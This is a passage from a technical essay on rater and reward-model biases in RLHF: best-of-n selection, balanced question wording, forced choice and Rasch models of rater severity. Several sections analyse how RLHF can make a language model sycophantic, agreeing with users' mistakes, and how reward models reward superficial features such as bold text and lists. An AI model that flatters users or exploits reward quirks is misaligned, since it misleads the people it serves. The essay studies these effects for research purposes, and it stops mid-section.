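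Zhang and colleagues' later experiments are better controlled because they applied different reward models to the same language model. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. With the reward model that had learned to give higher rewards to both bold text and lists, raising n to 256 increased the share of chosen answers with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9%, and with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Even the reward model trained without added biased pairs increased both shares.

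In both cases the odds rose by a factor of only about 1.4, a modest change for a reward model that scored the list version higher 80% of the time. This is probably because the prompt often determines whether an answer has a list. If all 256 answers to a recipe request contain lists, the reward model can't select for lists.

In Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a formula makes this precise. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that have a feature, m₁ the average of exp(r/β) over those answers, and m₀ the same average over the rest. At the optimum,

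change in share = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

If p is close to 0 or 1, the share barely moves, whatever the reward. Otherwise, whether it rises or falls depends on whether m₁ is larger than m₀.

When β is large and training changes little, this amounts to comparing average rewards. When β is small, a few very high rewards can outweigh the average. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with a user's mistake. Of those, 95% get a reward of 0 and 5% get 1, while every answer that corrects the user gets 0.2. Correcting answers therefore have the higher average reward, 0.2 compared with 0.05. With β = 1, training lowers the share of agreeing answers from 50% to 47%. With β = 0.2, training raises it to 75%, because the model shifts towards the few agreeing answers that get a reward of 1. A developer who checks only average rewards would miss this increase.

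Averages can also mislead one stage earlier, when votes are turned into rewards. Shapira and colleagues show that the average reward gap depends on raters' average log-odds of choosing agreement, not on how often agreement wins. Suppose raters compare each of ten agreeing answers with the same correction. Nine of the agreeing answers each win 60% of the time, and the tenth wins 1% of the time. Raters choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the agreeing answers' average reward is 0.09 lower than the correction's. The 59% preference for the more agreeable answer in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena therefore doesn't show whether a reward model trained on that data would favor agreement.

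To test their account, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As n grew, best-of-n sampling chose more sycophantic answers on those questions and less sycophantic answers on the others. The language model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

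So the reward gap predicts which way selection moves a model, even when the answers used to measure the gap and the answers used to test it come from different models. The experiment doesn't show where the gap came from. Shapira and colleagues put the bias into the users' questions rather than the raters' labels, and the reward models may have scored an endorsement highly because they couldn't identify the right answer.

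They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing it, which is β × log(m₁ / m₀) when m₁ is larger than m₀. In the example with β = 0.2, subtracting 0.22 from the reward of every agreeing answer keeps their share at 50%. To apply the penalty, the developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement with a mistake, and the trained model may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

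Repeated training can compound a bonus. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model with DPO, using the biased reward model to pick the best and worst of five answers to each prompt. Three rounds of this, each starting from the previous round's model, made bold text and lists much more common than a single pass over the same prompts did. The first round used only a third of the data but left the model about as biased as the single pass. This fits the formula, in which each round multiplies the odds by exp(λ/β) again.

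### A hypothesis about raters under strain

A rater's habits might also change during the work. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that people who spend long periods rating distressing material come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. The paper has no data on preference raters, and its evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderators and safety labellers, whose working conditions may be similar.

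Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example in which strain affects 20% of labels and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. They chose both figures for illustration, and nobody has measured either. Under these assumptions, a pair that would have split 50–50 splits 53–47, which adds 0.12 to the comforting answer's reward lead. With β = 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of that answer over the other by 11.

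Adding raters wouldn't average this shift away if the strain pushes them all in the same direction. Shared working conditions would also make the shift harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and judgements within a group correlate at 0.1, their labels estimate an average about as precisely as those of 48 independent raters.

The paper makes five predictions:

- Raters' preference for validating answers grows with their exposure to distressing content.
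- In trained models, the comforting style is strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on neutral questions.
- Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
- Affected models spend more of an answer on validation before they redirect the user.
- On prompts between a safety refusal and emotional support, affected models lean towards support.

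Only the first prediction is about raters, and testing it requires private company records. The other four could come true even if the hypothesis is wrong. Well-rested raters would also want more comfort in a reply to someone grieving than in a reply about tax forms, and a developer may ask for this in its guidelines. The paper compares its hypothesis with training that makes a model equally warm on every topic, which is an easy alternative to rule out.

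The hypothesised shift could pass into the reward model because it favours one kind of answer on one kind of prompt. If strain only made raters harsher about everything, the effect would cancel out when they compared answers.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have added acquiescence or extreme responding to preference labels and then retrained a reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues showed that removing some raters changes harm labels, but they didn't train a reward model on the resulting labels. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) estimates an offset and slope for each real rater and includes a test with a trained language model, but it doesn't add a known habit and measure its effects.

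The closest experiment is the robustness test by Afsharrad and colleagues. Their one-level shifts moved each strength label up or down at random. "Slightly better" could become a tie, but no preference could reverse. Extreme responding would instead move the same raters' labels toward the ends of the scale every time, so the reward model's stability under random shifts is weak evidence of how it would handle extreme responding.

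They also replaced labels with random ones, which does resemble one form of careless answering. Accuracy on RewardBench fell from 0.843 to 0.804 with a quarter of the labels random, to 0.757 with half and to 0.722 with three quarters. With all labels random, it was 0.532, about chance. This fits the earlier argument that random answers shrink differences without reversing them, though each figure seems to come from a single training run.

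Other simulations leave out habits altogether. The simulated raters in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality. This is more realistic than random errors, but the Bradley–Terry model already assumes this kind of noise, and every simulated rater has the same amount of it.

Researchers could run the missing experiment without new human raters. They could take answers whose quality is known, or treat a strong reward model's scores as the true quality, and generate labels from simulated raters with chosen offsets, slopes and tastes. They would then train a reward model on each set of labels, repeating each run several times because differences between runs can be as large as the effect being measured. The results could contradict the predictions of the derivation above.

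| Habit in the labels | How raters get their answers | Predicted effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Constant leniency or yes-saying, single answers | At random | More noise, same ranking on average |
| The same | Lenient raters get more short answers | A bonus for short answers |
| Constant leniency, same rater judges both answers | Either way | None, apart from rounding and the ends of the scale |
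| Saying yes when unsure, single answers | At random | A bonus for answers that are hard to check |
| Extreme responding by raters with an unusual taste, single ratings | At random | Their taste counts for more |

A useful control would replace enough labels at random to lower agreement between raters by the same amount. If constant leniency under random assignment did more damage than this control, the rater model would be incomplete. The researchers could measure a bonus by scoring edited pairs like those in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, such as a short and a long version of the same answer.

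They could then train a language model on each reward. In the earlier example of uneven assignment, leniency gave short answers an advantage of 0.56. With β = 0.5, that should roughly triple the odds of a short answer, while random assignment should leave the odds about the same. Such a simulation could show how much a habit of a given strength affects the trained model, but not how strong real raters' habits are.

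## Correcting by design: balanced questions, swapped order and forced choice

Survey researchers often deal with response styles by changing the form of their questions before anyone answers, and developers who collect preference data can do the same. Most of these changes add little to labeling costs because raters give the same number of labels.

### How balanced items work

In a set of balanced items, agreeing with half of the questions means the opposite of agreeing with the other half. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are harmful and acquiescence adds 10 percentage points to the share of yes answers, whatever the question. That is about the size the survey researcher Jon Krosnick estimated in 1999, according to *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*. "Is this harmful?" then gets 40 + 10 = 50% yes, and "Is this safe?" gets 60 + 10 = 70% yes. Taken alone, the two questions put harm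 at 50% and at 30%. Together they give

harm = (0.50 + 1 − 0.70) / 2 = 0.40

acquiescence = (0.50 + 0.70 − 1) / 2 = 0.10

Acquiescence raises one estimate of harm and lowers the other by the same amount, so averaging the two cancels it. The second formula halves the excess over 100%, the same measure that revealed yes-saying in AI raters.

To use this for safety labels, a developer can pick one of the two wordings at random for each judgement, record "not safe" as "harmful", and pool the labels. A regression reward model trained on them learns the average, which is free of acquiescence if the formula's assumption holds. The developer also needs to store the wording with each label to measure acquiescence later.

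Personality researchers also correct each person's answers. In *Measuring single constructs by single items*, Konstabel, Lönnqvist and colleagues (2017) built a 30-item questionnaire with three items in each direction for every trait. They took each person's average raw answer as a measure of acquiescence and, in one version, subtracted it from all of that person's answers. This made the items for a trait agree slightly better with one another, but the scores predicted feelings and behaviour no better than before. With three items in each direction, acquiescence already cancels out of a trait's total, and so does the correction, so the total should stay the same.

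### When the wordings attract different amounts of yes-saying

The calculation assumes that yes-saying raises agreement equally for both wordings. If it adds 10 points to "Is this harmful?" and only 4 to "Is this safe?", the shares answering yes are 50% and 64%, and the estimate of harm is 43% instead of 40%. The error is half the difference between the two gains. Konstabel and colleagues list equal yes-saying among the "improbable assumptions" behind balanced scales, along with the assumption that acquiescence works the same way whether or not an item contains a negation. The size of the bias also varied greatly from one claim to another in Hill and Roberts's opposite-wording experiments, which gives little reason to expect equality.

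The assumption fails automatically when some raters say yes to everything, because they can only change a label that would otherwise have been a no. In the earlier example, 2% of answers were harmful and 5% of labels came from such raters. "Is this harmful?" got 6.9% yes and "Is this safe?" got 98.1%. The balanced estimate is 4.4%, more than double the true share. A different formula recovers the right figure:

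share who always say yes = 0.069 + 0.981 − 1 = 0.05

harm = (0.069 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05) = 0.02

The choice of formula hardly matters near the middle of the range. This formula gives 37.5% for the 50% and 70% above, close to the balanced estimate of 40%. For rare harms the choice does matter, so a developer has to know which kind of yes-saying the raters have.

Misread negations also distort the estimate most when harm is rare. Suppose nobody acquiesces, but one rater in ten overlooks the "not" in "Is this answer not harmful?" With 40% of answers harmful, the balanced estimate is 41%. With 2% harmful, raters wrongly say no for a tenth of the harmless answers, and the estimate rises to 6.8%. Several of the AI decision models in *Probable but Not Valid* also seemed to have trouble with reversed statements.

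Using an opposite word such as "safe" avoids the negation, but a pair of opposites rarely covers every case. Suppose 40% of answers are harmful, 50% are safe and raters consider the other 10% neither. The balanced estimate of harmful answers is then 45%, and careful raters appear to favor "no" even if they have no response style. Even exact opposites can differ in tone. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) cites the classic survey finding that people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertisements.

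Some questions have no sensible reverse. For *SENNA Inventory for the Assessment of Social and Emotional Skills*, Primi, Santos and colleagues (2021) wrote opposed statements about what Brazilian school students typically do, such as "I'm original, I have new ideas" and "I don't have a lot of imagination". They did not balance the questions about how well students can do something, because it makes no sense to ask how well a person can't write stories.

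The shares of yes answers to the two wordings can't determine three unknowns: the true share of harmful cases and the rate of yes-saying on each wording. The obvious cases used earlier to detect careless raters can supply the missing information, because their correct answers are known and wrong yeses can be counted. If raters say yes mainly when they are unsure, though, the error rate on obvious cases gives only a lower limit on yes-saying.

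Reversing a question can also show whether a rater leans towards a word, such as "no", or a verdict, such as rejection. *AMEL* (2026) examines AI raters whose earlier verdicts remain in context, and finds that a run of "no" answers sways later judgements more than a run of "yes" answers. To find out why, the study replaced "Is this code production-ready?" with "Should this code be rejected?" With GPT-4.1 Nano, the run of "no" answers had the larger effect under both questions, which suggests that the model leans towards the word rather than towards rejection. But the test used 21 items, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

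### Counterparts for preference data

Most preference data come from comparisons, where raters can't answer "yes", but the same principle applies. Researchers can vary a feature that shouldn't affect the choice, so that a rater's habit pushes half of the labels one way and half the other.

| Change to the task | What it deals with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Ask "harmful?" of half and "safe?" of half | Acquiescence, if equal for both wordings | Social desirability |
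| Swap the order of the answers | Any advantage from being shown first or last | A smaller gap between the answers |
| Ask "which is worse?" beside "which is better?" | A habit of clicking one side | Real differences between choosing and rejecting |
| Replace agree/disagree with options written for the question | The habit of agreeing | Leniency and scale habits |
| Repeat some items | Nothing directly, but it reveals unstable answers | Any steady habit |
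| Forced choice between answers | Acquiescence and leniency | Position habit and social desirability |

Swapping the order works best when the developer puts each model first in exactly half the comparisons instead of flipping a coin for each pair. In 100 comparisons between two models, a coin will sometimes put one model first 60 times. With the gap of 0.5 and push of 1.0 used earlier, that imbalance alone raises that model's win rate by about four percentage points. Exact balance prevents this and requires nothing extra, but it doesn't remove the shrinkage that any position habit causes. The developer can undo that only by fitting a model that includes position.

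Asking which answer is worse cancels a habit of clicking one side, without moving the answers. A rater who habitually clicks left makes the left answer win under "Which is better?" and lose under "Which is worse?" In the same example, the better answer, shown first, wins 82% of the time under the usual question and 38% under the reversed one, as if the developer had moved it to second place. A rater who comes to prefer whichever answer they read first would favour it under both questions. Testing both orders with both questions would therefore separate a clicking habit from an effect of reading order, but nobody seems to have tried this with people who compare language-model answers.

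Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating a small number of items in each dataset and excluding or down-weighting responses that show no underlying preference. They also accept that a person who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning. That person would give the same answer twice only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for someone guessing. Distinguishing the two by two standard errors takes about 64 repeated pairs per rater, so a handful of repeats will catch only raters whose answers to easy questions change.

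### Does "which is worse?" mirror "which is better?"

Pairing "which answer is better?" with "which answer is worse?" assumes that people who call one answer better would call the other worse. Psychologists have tested this assumption for thirty years. In 1993, Eldar Shafir described two divorced parents to participants. The first was average in every respect, while the second had striking advantages, such as a very close relationship with the child, and striking drawbacks, such as a lot of work-related travel. When asked which parent to award custody to, 64% chose the second parent, and when asked which parent to deny custody to, 55% chose the same one. If the assumption held, the two figures would add up to 100%, but they came to 119%. Shafir's explanation, which he called compatibility, was that people look for strengths when choosing and for faults when rejecting.

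Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, tried to replicate Shafir's result by giving all eight of his problems to 1,026 people recruited online. Only two problems showed effects like the original ones, two showed the opposite and four showed no clear effect. The custody figures added up to 101.8%.

Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, replied that people now saw the original descriptions differently. Average working hours, for example, had been neutral in the original pilot tests but now struck people as attractive. With newly tested descriptions, 71% of participants awarded custody to the parent with striking features and 57% denied it to the same parent, a total of 128%. In another version, the total was 119%.

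Ganzach (2025), in *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility*, offers a simpler account in which rejecting is harder than choosing and therefore noisier. Suppose 70% of people prefer A and choosing is free of noise, so 70% choose A. If noise pulls the rejecting group ten points towards an even split, 40% reject A instead of 30%, and the shares choosing and rejecting A add up to 110%. The same account predicts a total below 100% when the option with striking features is less popular. Chandrashekar and colleagues found this pattern for a political candidate whom 9.3% voted for and 70.9% voted against.

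But noise can't explain the new custody result. Noise can raise a popular option's rejection rate towards 50% but not above it, and 57% of participants rejected the parent whom 71% chose. With roughly 276 people answering each question, 57% is a little over two standard errors above 50%, so the evidence for compatibility is decent but not overwhelming.

The two accounts have different consequences for reward models. If rejecting is merely noisier, labels from "Which is worse?" shrink the gaps between answers but keep their order, so a developer who uses them loses some precision. If compatibility is right, the wording of the question can change which answer wins. If a brilliant answer with one serious error and a dull, correct answer split raters as the two parents did, the brilliant answer would have a Bradley–Terry lead of 0.90 under "Which is better?" and trail by 0.28 under "Which is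 worse?" Pooling the labels would give it a lead of 0.28, but this would mix two kinds of judgement without correcting either.

A developer collecting safety data may want raters to focus on faults. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports that reward models distinguish more finely among positive words than among negative ones, and suggests that this may be partly because raters are always asked which response is better. The study examined finished reward models and did not vary the question put to raters, so this explanation remains a conjecture, but it would be easy to test.

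### Answer options and screen layout

A developer can ask raters how helpful an answer is, with options from "not at all" to "extremely", instead of asking whether they agree that it is helpful. This gives raters no statement to agree with, but lenient raters can still choose the high end of the scale too often.

Rewording the answer options can at least stop scores from piling up at the top. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), people who run surveys for online platforms report that it is hard to get anything but a 4 or 5 on five-point scales. YouTube has used a scale running from "not good" through "good", "very good" and "extremely good" to "absolutely outstanding". Four of the five options are favourable, so a lenient rater can still separate good from excellent. The same practitioners get different answers when they ask "Does this post make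 you angry?" than when they ask whether it would make people angry. Surveys have long used indirect questions like the second to reduce social desirability bias, but the two questions may also have different true answers.

Even precisely defined options can leave room for a rater's response style. The HelpSteer3 guidelines that Wang and colleagues published tell raters to choose "better" for a difference of one or two points in overall helpfulness and "much better" for a difference of at least two. A two-point difference fits both options, so a rater who favors strong words may choose "much better" where another rater would choose "better".

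Screen layout affects both the labels and the models trained on them. Kern and colleagues randomly assigned 917 annotators to five versions of a task in which they judged whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. All versions used the same 3,000 tweets and definitions.

| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
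| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds, perhaps because annotators could move on after ticking one box. When annotators went through all their tweets twice, they gave fewer positive labels for whichever category came second, which Kern and colleagues suspect was due to fatigue. If they are right, tired annotators said no more often, the opposite of what survey research on mental load would suggest. Developers therefore can't assume that tired raters will acquiesce.

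Kern and colleagues then trained a classifier on each set of labels. Tested on labels from all five layouts, the classifier trained on single-screen labels identified offensive language with 77.2% accuracy, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. The study used classifiers, but a regression reward model fitted to the same labels would also learn a different average from each layout. Rotating the order of the questions between annotators spreads the effect of order evenly, as swapping the order of two answers does.

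### What forced choice gains and costs

Forced choice blocks acquiescence because the rater can't agree with both options. It also yields less information, and the best measurement of that loss comes from personality testing. In *Controlling for Response Biases in Self-Report Scales*, Kreitchmann, Abad and colleagues (2019) had psychology students in Madrid respond to the same statements in two formats, rating each one on its own and choosing which of two described them better. After dropping weak items, the researchers compared 40 ratings with 20 choices for 279 students. They scored the ratings twice, once without correction and once with a statistical model that estimated and removed each student's acquiescence and social desirability.

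| | Ratings, uncorrected | Ratings, corrected by model | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability, average of five traits | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Correlation with acquiescence, average of five traits | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Correlation of agreeableness with social desirability | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.26 |

Kreitchmann and colleagues conclude that forced-choice scores were unrelated to acquiescence, while the model failed to remove it from the ratings. The results are in the expected direction but are less decisive than this conclusion suggests. Single traits' correlations with acquiescence ranged from −0.03 to 0.11 for forced choice and from 0.05 to 0.15 for corrected ratings, each with a standard error of about 0.06. The measure of acquiescence was also poor, with a reliability of 0.55.

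The questionnaire was also unbalanced, with three in four statements pointing in the same direction, so the statistical model had little to distinguish a student who really was sociable, calm and organised from one who agreed with everything. Kreitchmann and colleagues suggest that the correction failed because of this imbalance. Another study, which used two statements in the favoured direction for each one against it, had found almost no acquiescence left after a similar correction. Balanced wording therefore helps even when a developer plans to correct labels statistically.

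The model overcorrected for social desirability. Corrected agreeableness scores hardly correlated with it, but their correlation with the forced-choice measure of agreeableness also fell, from 0.49 to 0.25. Kindness is itself socially desirable, and the model removed part of it as bias. Forced choice kept more of the trait but also more of the bias, especially when one statement in a pair was more flattering than the other.

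Forced choice had lower reliability partly because 20 choices between two options hold less information than 40 ratings on a five-point scale. By the standard formula for test length, raising the average reliability from 0.58 to 0.80 would take about 58 pairs instead of 20. That somewhat overstates the extra effort, since students make choices faster than they give ratings, and a response habit that affects all the ratings makes them look more reliable than they are. The threefold increase won't carry over exactly to preference data, which measure answers rather than people, but a developer who switches from ratings to choices should plan to collect more labels.

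### Choices give relative levels only

Psychologists call scores ipsative when they compare a person's traits with one another but not with other people's, as in the questionnaires that Bürkner studied. If Anna has a sociability of 5 and a calmness of 4, and Ben has 2 and 1, both favour "I am sociable" over "I am calm" by one point, although Anna scores higher on both traits. Jansen and Schulze (2023) explain in *Linear Factor Analytic Thurstonian Forced-Choice Models* that with simple scoring, every respondent distributes the same number of points, so all totals are equal. More elaborate models still have to fix one value arbitrarily and estimate the rest relative to it.

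Mixing the direction of the statements helps. A choice between "I am sociable" and "I am tense" depends on sociability minus tenseness, which is the same as sociability plus calmness. Anna then scores 9 and Ben 3, so the scores show the difference in their levels. But "tense" is the less flattering option, so people who want to look good avoid it. In *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?*, Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020) simulated questionnaires that avoid this problem by keeping all statements in the same direction. The scores stayed partly ipsative even with 30 traits.

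A reward model trained on comparisons has the same gap in its data. Raters compare answers to one prompt, so the labels determine only the differences between those answers' rewards, not their overall level. Suppose two answers to a coding question are both excellent, two answers to a medical question are both dangerous, and in each pair 60% of raters prefer the first. The Bradley–Terry loss is smallest when the first answer's reward is 0.41 higher, so rewards of about 0.2 and −0.2 fit the excellent pair and the dangerous pair equally well.

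| | Actual quality | Rewards that fit the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Coding answers | Both excellent | 0.2 and −0.2 |
| Medical answers | Both dangerous | 0.2 and −0.2 |

One network scores all prompts, and it gives each prompt a baseline reward level that comes from the underlying language model and from patterns shared between prompts. The labels do not constrain this level. As the formula for the trained model showed, it cancels in training and matters only when a developer compares rewards across prompts. A filter that keeps answers with a reward above zero would keep one dangerous medical answer and discard one excellent coding answer. A rising average reward could mean that the model has improved or that users have started asking about topics with a higher arbitrary level. A system that declines to answer when its best reward is low also depends on this arbitrary level.

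Comparing two answers removes both the rater's offset and the answers' overall level, because each adds the same amount to both answers. To recover the level, raters have to judge answers against an outside standard, such as whether each is good enough to send to a user, and this brings back leniency and acquiescence. A sensible compromise is to learn the order of answers from comparisons and the level from a smaller set of single judgements. Balanced wording would limit acquiescence in those judgements, and assigning raters at random across prompts would keep one team's leniency from raising the level of its own prompts.

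Raters could also compare answers to two different prompts and choose the one that serves its own user better. This keeps the forced choice and makes reward levels comparable across prompts. The judgement is harder, though, and a rater who finds medicine more important than code may favour medical answers regardless of their quality.

### Training raters and rewording the question

A developer can also try to change how raters decide. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game in which a vehicle moves across a grid, loses one point per step, collects coins and earns 50 points for reaching a goal. The researchers taught participants these point values, which made up the true reward, and then asked them to compare short stretches of two paths.

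People can judge such a stretch in at least two ways. They can add up the points earned within it or ask how far the driver departed from the best possible moves. A path that picks up a coin while heading away from the goal looks good by the first standard and bad by the second. An algorithm based on one standard will learn a distorted reward if raters use the other.

Showing participants the relevant totals moved their choices clearly towards either standard, but real developers don't know the true reward, so they can't show it. In a more practical approach, ten people per condition learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised with feedback and then compared 50 pairs. Their choices fitted the standard they had learned significantly better than those of an untrained group. Learned rewards improved for the standard based on good decisions but got worse for the one based on points,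 which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to a limit on what can be inferred from such choices.

People trained on the vehicle game then judged a different game with a spaceship, and only the training in adding up points carried over. Those who had learned the harder calculation reported more trouble concentrating. Long instructions may therefore tire raters, and according to Krosnick's account of satisficing, tired raters rely more on habits. Developers who train raters to remove one bias should check whether the training has increased another.

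Rewording the question had smaller effects. Each condition had nine people. Compared with the neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?", asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people significantly towards choosing by total points. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them slightly towards the other standard, but not significantly. Rewards learned from answers to either reworded question led to near-optimal play more often than rewards learned from answers to the neutral one.

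These significance tests treat each comparison as a separate observation, although several dozen come from the same person. With nine or ten people per group, one unusual participant could account for much of an effect. The experiments also concern how raters interpret the question, which differs from a response style. A rater who always picks the left path would do so under any of these wordings.

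For language-model answers, the closest parallel is the word "better", which one rater may read as more correct and another as more pleasant. Asking "Which answer would you rather receive?" or "Which answer is more accurate?" could reduce that ambiguity, but the effect of a new wording is hard to predict. In a version of the game with random teleports, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where each path ended up. The question had no significant effect in that direction, but it significantly shifted choices towards judging the quality of the decisions. A pilot on pairs with a known right answer would reveal such an unexpected effect before thousands of labels were collected.

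## Correcting by statistics: models of the rater

Changing the questions helps only with future labels. For labels already collected, a developer can fit a rater model, a statistical model that estimates the quality of answers and the habits of raters together. The developer must know which rater gave each label, and the model relies on assumptions about raters that the developer can't always test with the data.

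### The many-facet Rasch model

Educational testers have corrected for harsh and lenient examiners since long before anyone trained a reward model. Their most widely used tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = quality − item difficulty − rater severity − threshold_k

P_k is the probability that the rater gives score k. An item is a question the rater answers about each piece of work, such as how accurate it is. The threshold describes how hard it is to move from score k − 1 to k.

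Suppose an answer has a quality of 1, and the item difficulty and the threshold between 3 and 4 are both 0. For a rater with a severity of 0.5, the log-odds of a 4 over a 3 are 0.5, so a rater who gives one of those two scores has a 62% chance of giving the 4. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, that chance is 82%.

Severity is the rater offset with its sign reversed. But the Rasch model predicts the probability of each whole-number score, so it handles the ends of the scale better than subtraction does. Under this model, two 5s from a very lenient rater are weak evidence, because that rater gives many answers a 5.

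The model makes the strong assumptions that all raters are equally consistent and that each rater is equally severe on everything they judge, as Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) point out in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*. Their version gives each rater a slope as well as thresholds. It also lets a rater's ability to tell good from bad change over a session and each score depend on what the rater judged just before. A model like this could detect tiredness or the effects of strain that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect, but it requires estimating many more quantities.

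### Why raters must overlap

Suppose Ana and Ben score one batch of answers, Carla and Dev score another, and the first batch averages a point higher. Either its answers are better or Ana and Ben are more lenient. Adding 1 to both the quality of every answer in the first batch and Ana's and Ben's severity leaves each difference between quality and severity unchanged. The model then predicts the same scores, so we can't tell which explanation is true by collecting more data of this kind.

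If Ana also scores ten of the answers Carla scored, the average difference between their scores on those ten estimates the difference in their severity. If the random noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1 point, that estimate has a standard error of about 0.45 points. With 100 shared answers, the standard error falls to about 0.14. Not every pair of raters needs to share answers, as long as a chain of shared answers connects them all.

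Assigning responses to raters at random can partly substitute for overlap between raters, because the developer can then assume that every rater's batch is equally good on average. Missing ratings are otherwise not a major problem. In simulations by Stafford, Wolfe and colleagues (*Detecting Rater Effects under Rating Designs with Varying Levels of Missingness*), they had a negligible effect on how well the model detected severe raters and those who kept to the middle of the scale.

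Even when the raters overlap, researchers have to choose where zero lies on the scale. *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring* (2024) gives a common choice, in which the item difficulties and the thresholds each sum to zero and quality follows a normal distribution. This choice is harmless within one analysis but can cause problems when researchers compare results from several.

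### A new ranking of summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied the Rasch model to data from an early OpenAI project that used human feedback to train models to summarise. Fifteen trained raters had given 6,312 ratings to summaries of news articles, scoring each from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources: 17 versions of language models, human writers, and a baseline that copied the article's first three sentences.

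On raw averages, the best language model was T5, which was trained on example summaries. Another model trained on examples came second, and a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback came third. After the adjustment for raters, the 6.7-billion-parameter model and a smaller one trained on human feedback ranked highest, ahead of both T5 and the human-written summaries.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some systems had looked strong only because lenient raters scored them. This is hard to reconcile with how OpenAI collected the data, because most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they saw. A lenient rater would therefore have raised every system's average by about the same amount. Balancing raters across systems in this way also made Riley and colleagues' machine translation rankings more stable.

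Converting the scores into log-odds could have changed the order instead, because it stretches differences near the ends of the scale, where many of these scores lay. A simpler model with no rater terms had already moved the 6.7-billion-parameter model up to second place among the language models. The order could also have changed because Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate Rasch model for each system, as they could not estimate a joint one. Each fit has its own zero point, and they don't explain how they put the 19 fits on a common scale.

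Each rater also scored only about 22 summaries from each system on average, which is little data for estimating that rater's severity and six thresholds. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept, and they report no test of whether chance could have produced the new order. Sunkavalli ran such a test on AI essay raters and found that chance could explain the size of every reversal that appeared after adjusting for severity.

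The estimates for individual raters look more useful than the new ranking. Three of the fifteen were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, number 10, also strongly favored the middle of the scale. A developer could use such estimates to decide whose work to check or whom to retrain, without changing any scores.

### Middle responding means wide thresholds

Widely spread thresholds indicate that a rater avoids the high and low scores. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish contradict themselves about this: they first write, incorrectly, that such raters have closely spaced thresholds, and later that they have widely spread ones.

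We can apply the two sets of thresholds from the earlier veterinary example to an answer of middling quality (0), rated on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Rater's thresholds | Gives a 3 | Gives a 1 or a 5 |
|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, 1, 3 | 56% | 2% |
| −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 28% | 25% |

When the thresholds are far apart, an answer has to be very good or very bad before the rater leaves the middle. Eckes and Jin (2021), in *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment*, give the same explanation, and use a model that puts the habit into one number for each rater:

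log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = quality − item difficulty − rater severity − width_j × threshold_k

A width above 1 spreads rater j's thresholds apart and describes middle responding, while a width below 1 squeezes them together and describes extreme responding. Estimating one width per rater takes less data than estimating every threshold separately for each rater. In simulations that Eckes and Jin cite, leaving out the width biased the estimates when raters differed in it, and including it did little harm when they didn't.

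*Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments* (Jin and Eckes, 2022) found that adding the width to the model had a modest effect on real examinations, moving examinees by an average of about five ranks in a writing test and three in a speaking test. Jin and Eckes also compared ways to detect raters who favor middle scores. One good sign is that a rater scores strong work lower than the model expects and weak work higher. The standard deviation of a rater's scores also did well, and a developer can compute it without a model, but it allows a fair comparison only if the raters saw similar material.

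### An offset and a slope for each rater

Public preference data rarely have the overlap that a Rasch model needs. In PRISM, participants held their own conversations, so two people seldom rated the same answer. PEBS, a method by Raj, gets around this by using a reward model's score as the common measure of quality:

rater's score = slope_j × reward + offset_j + noise

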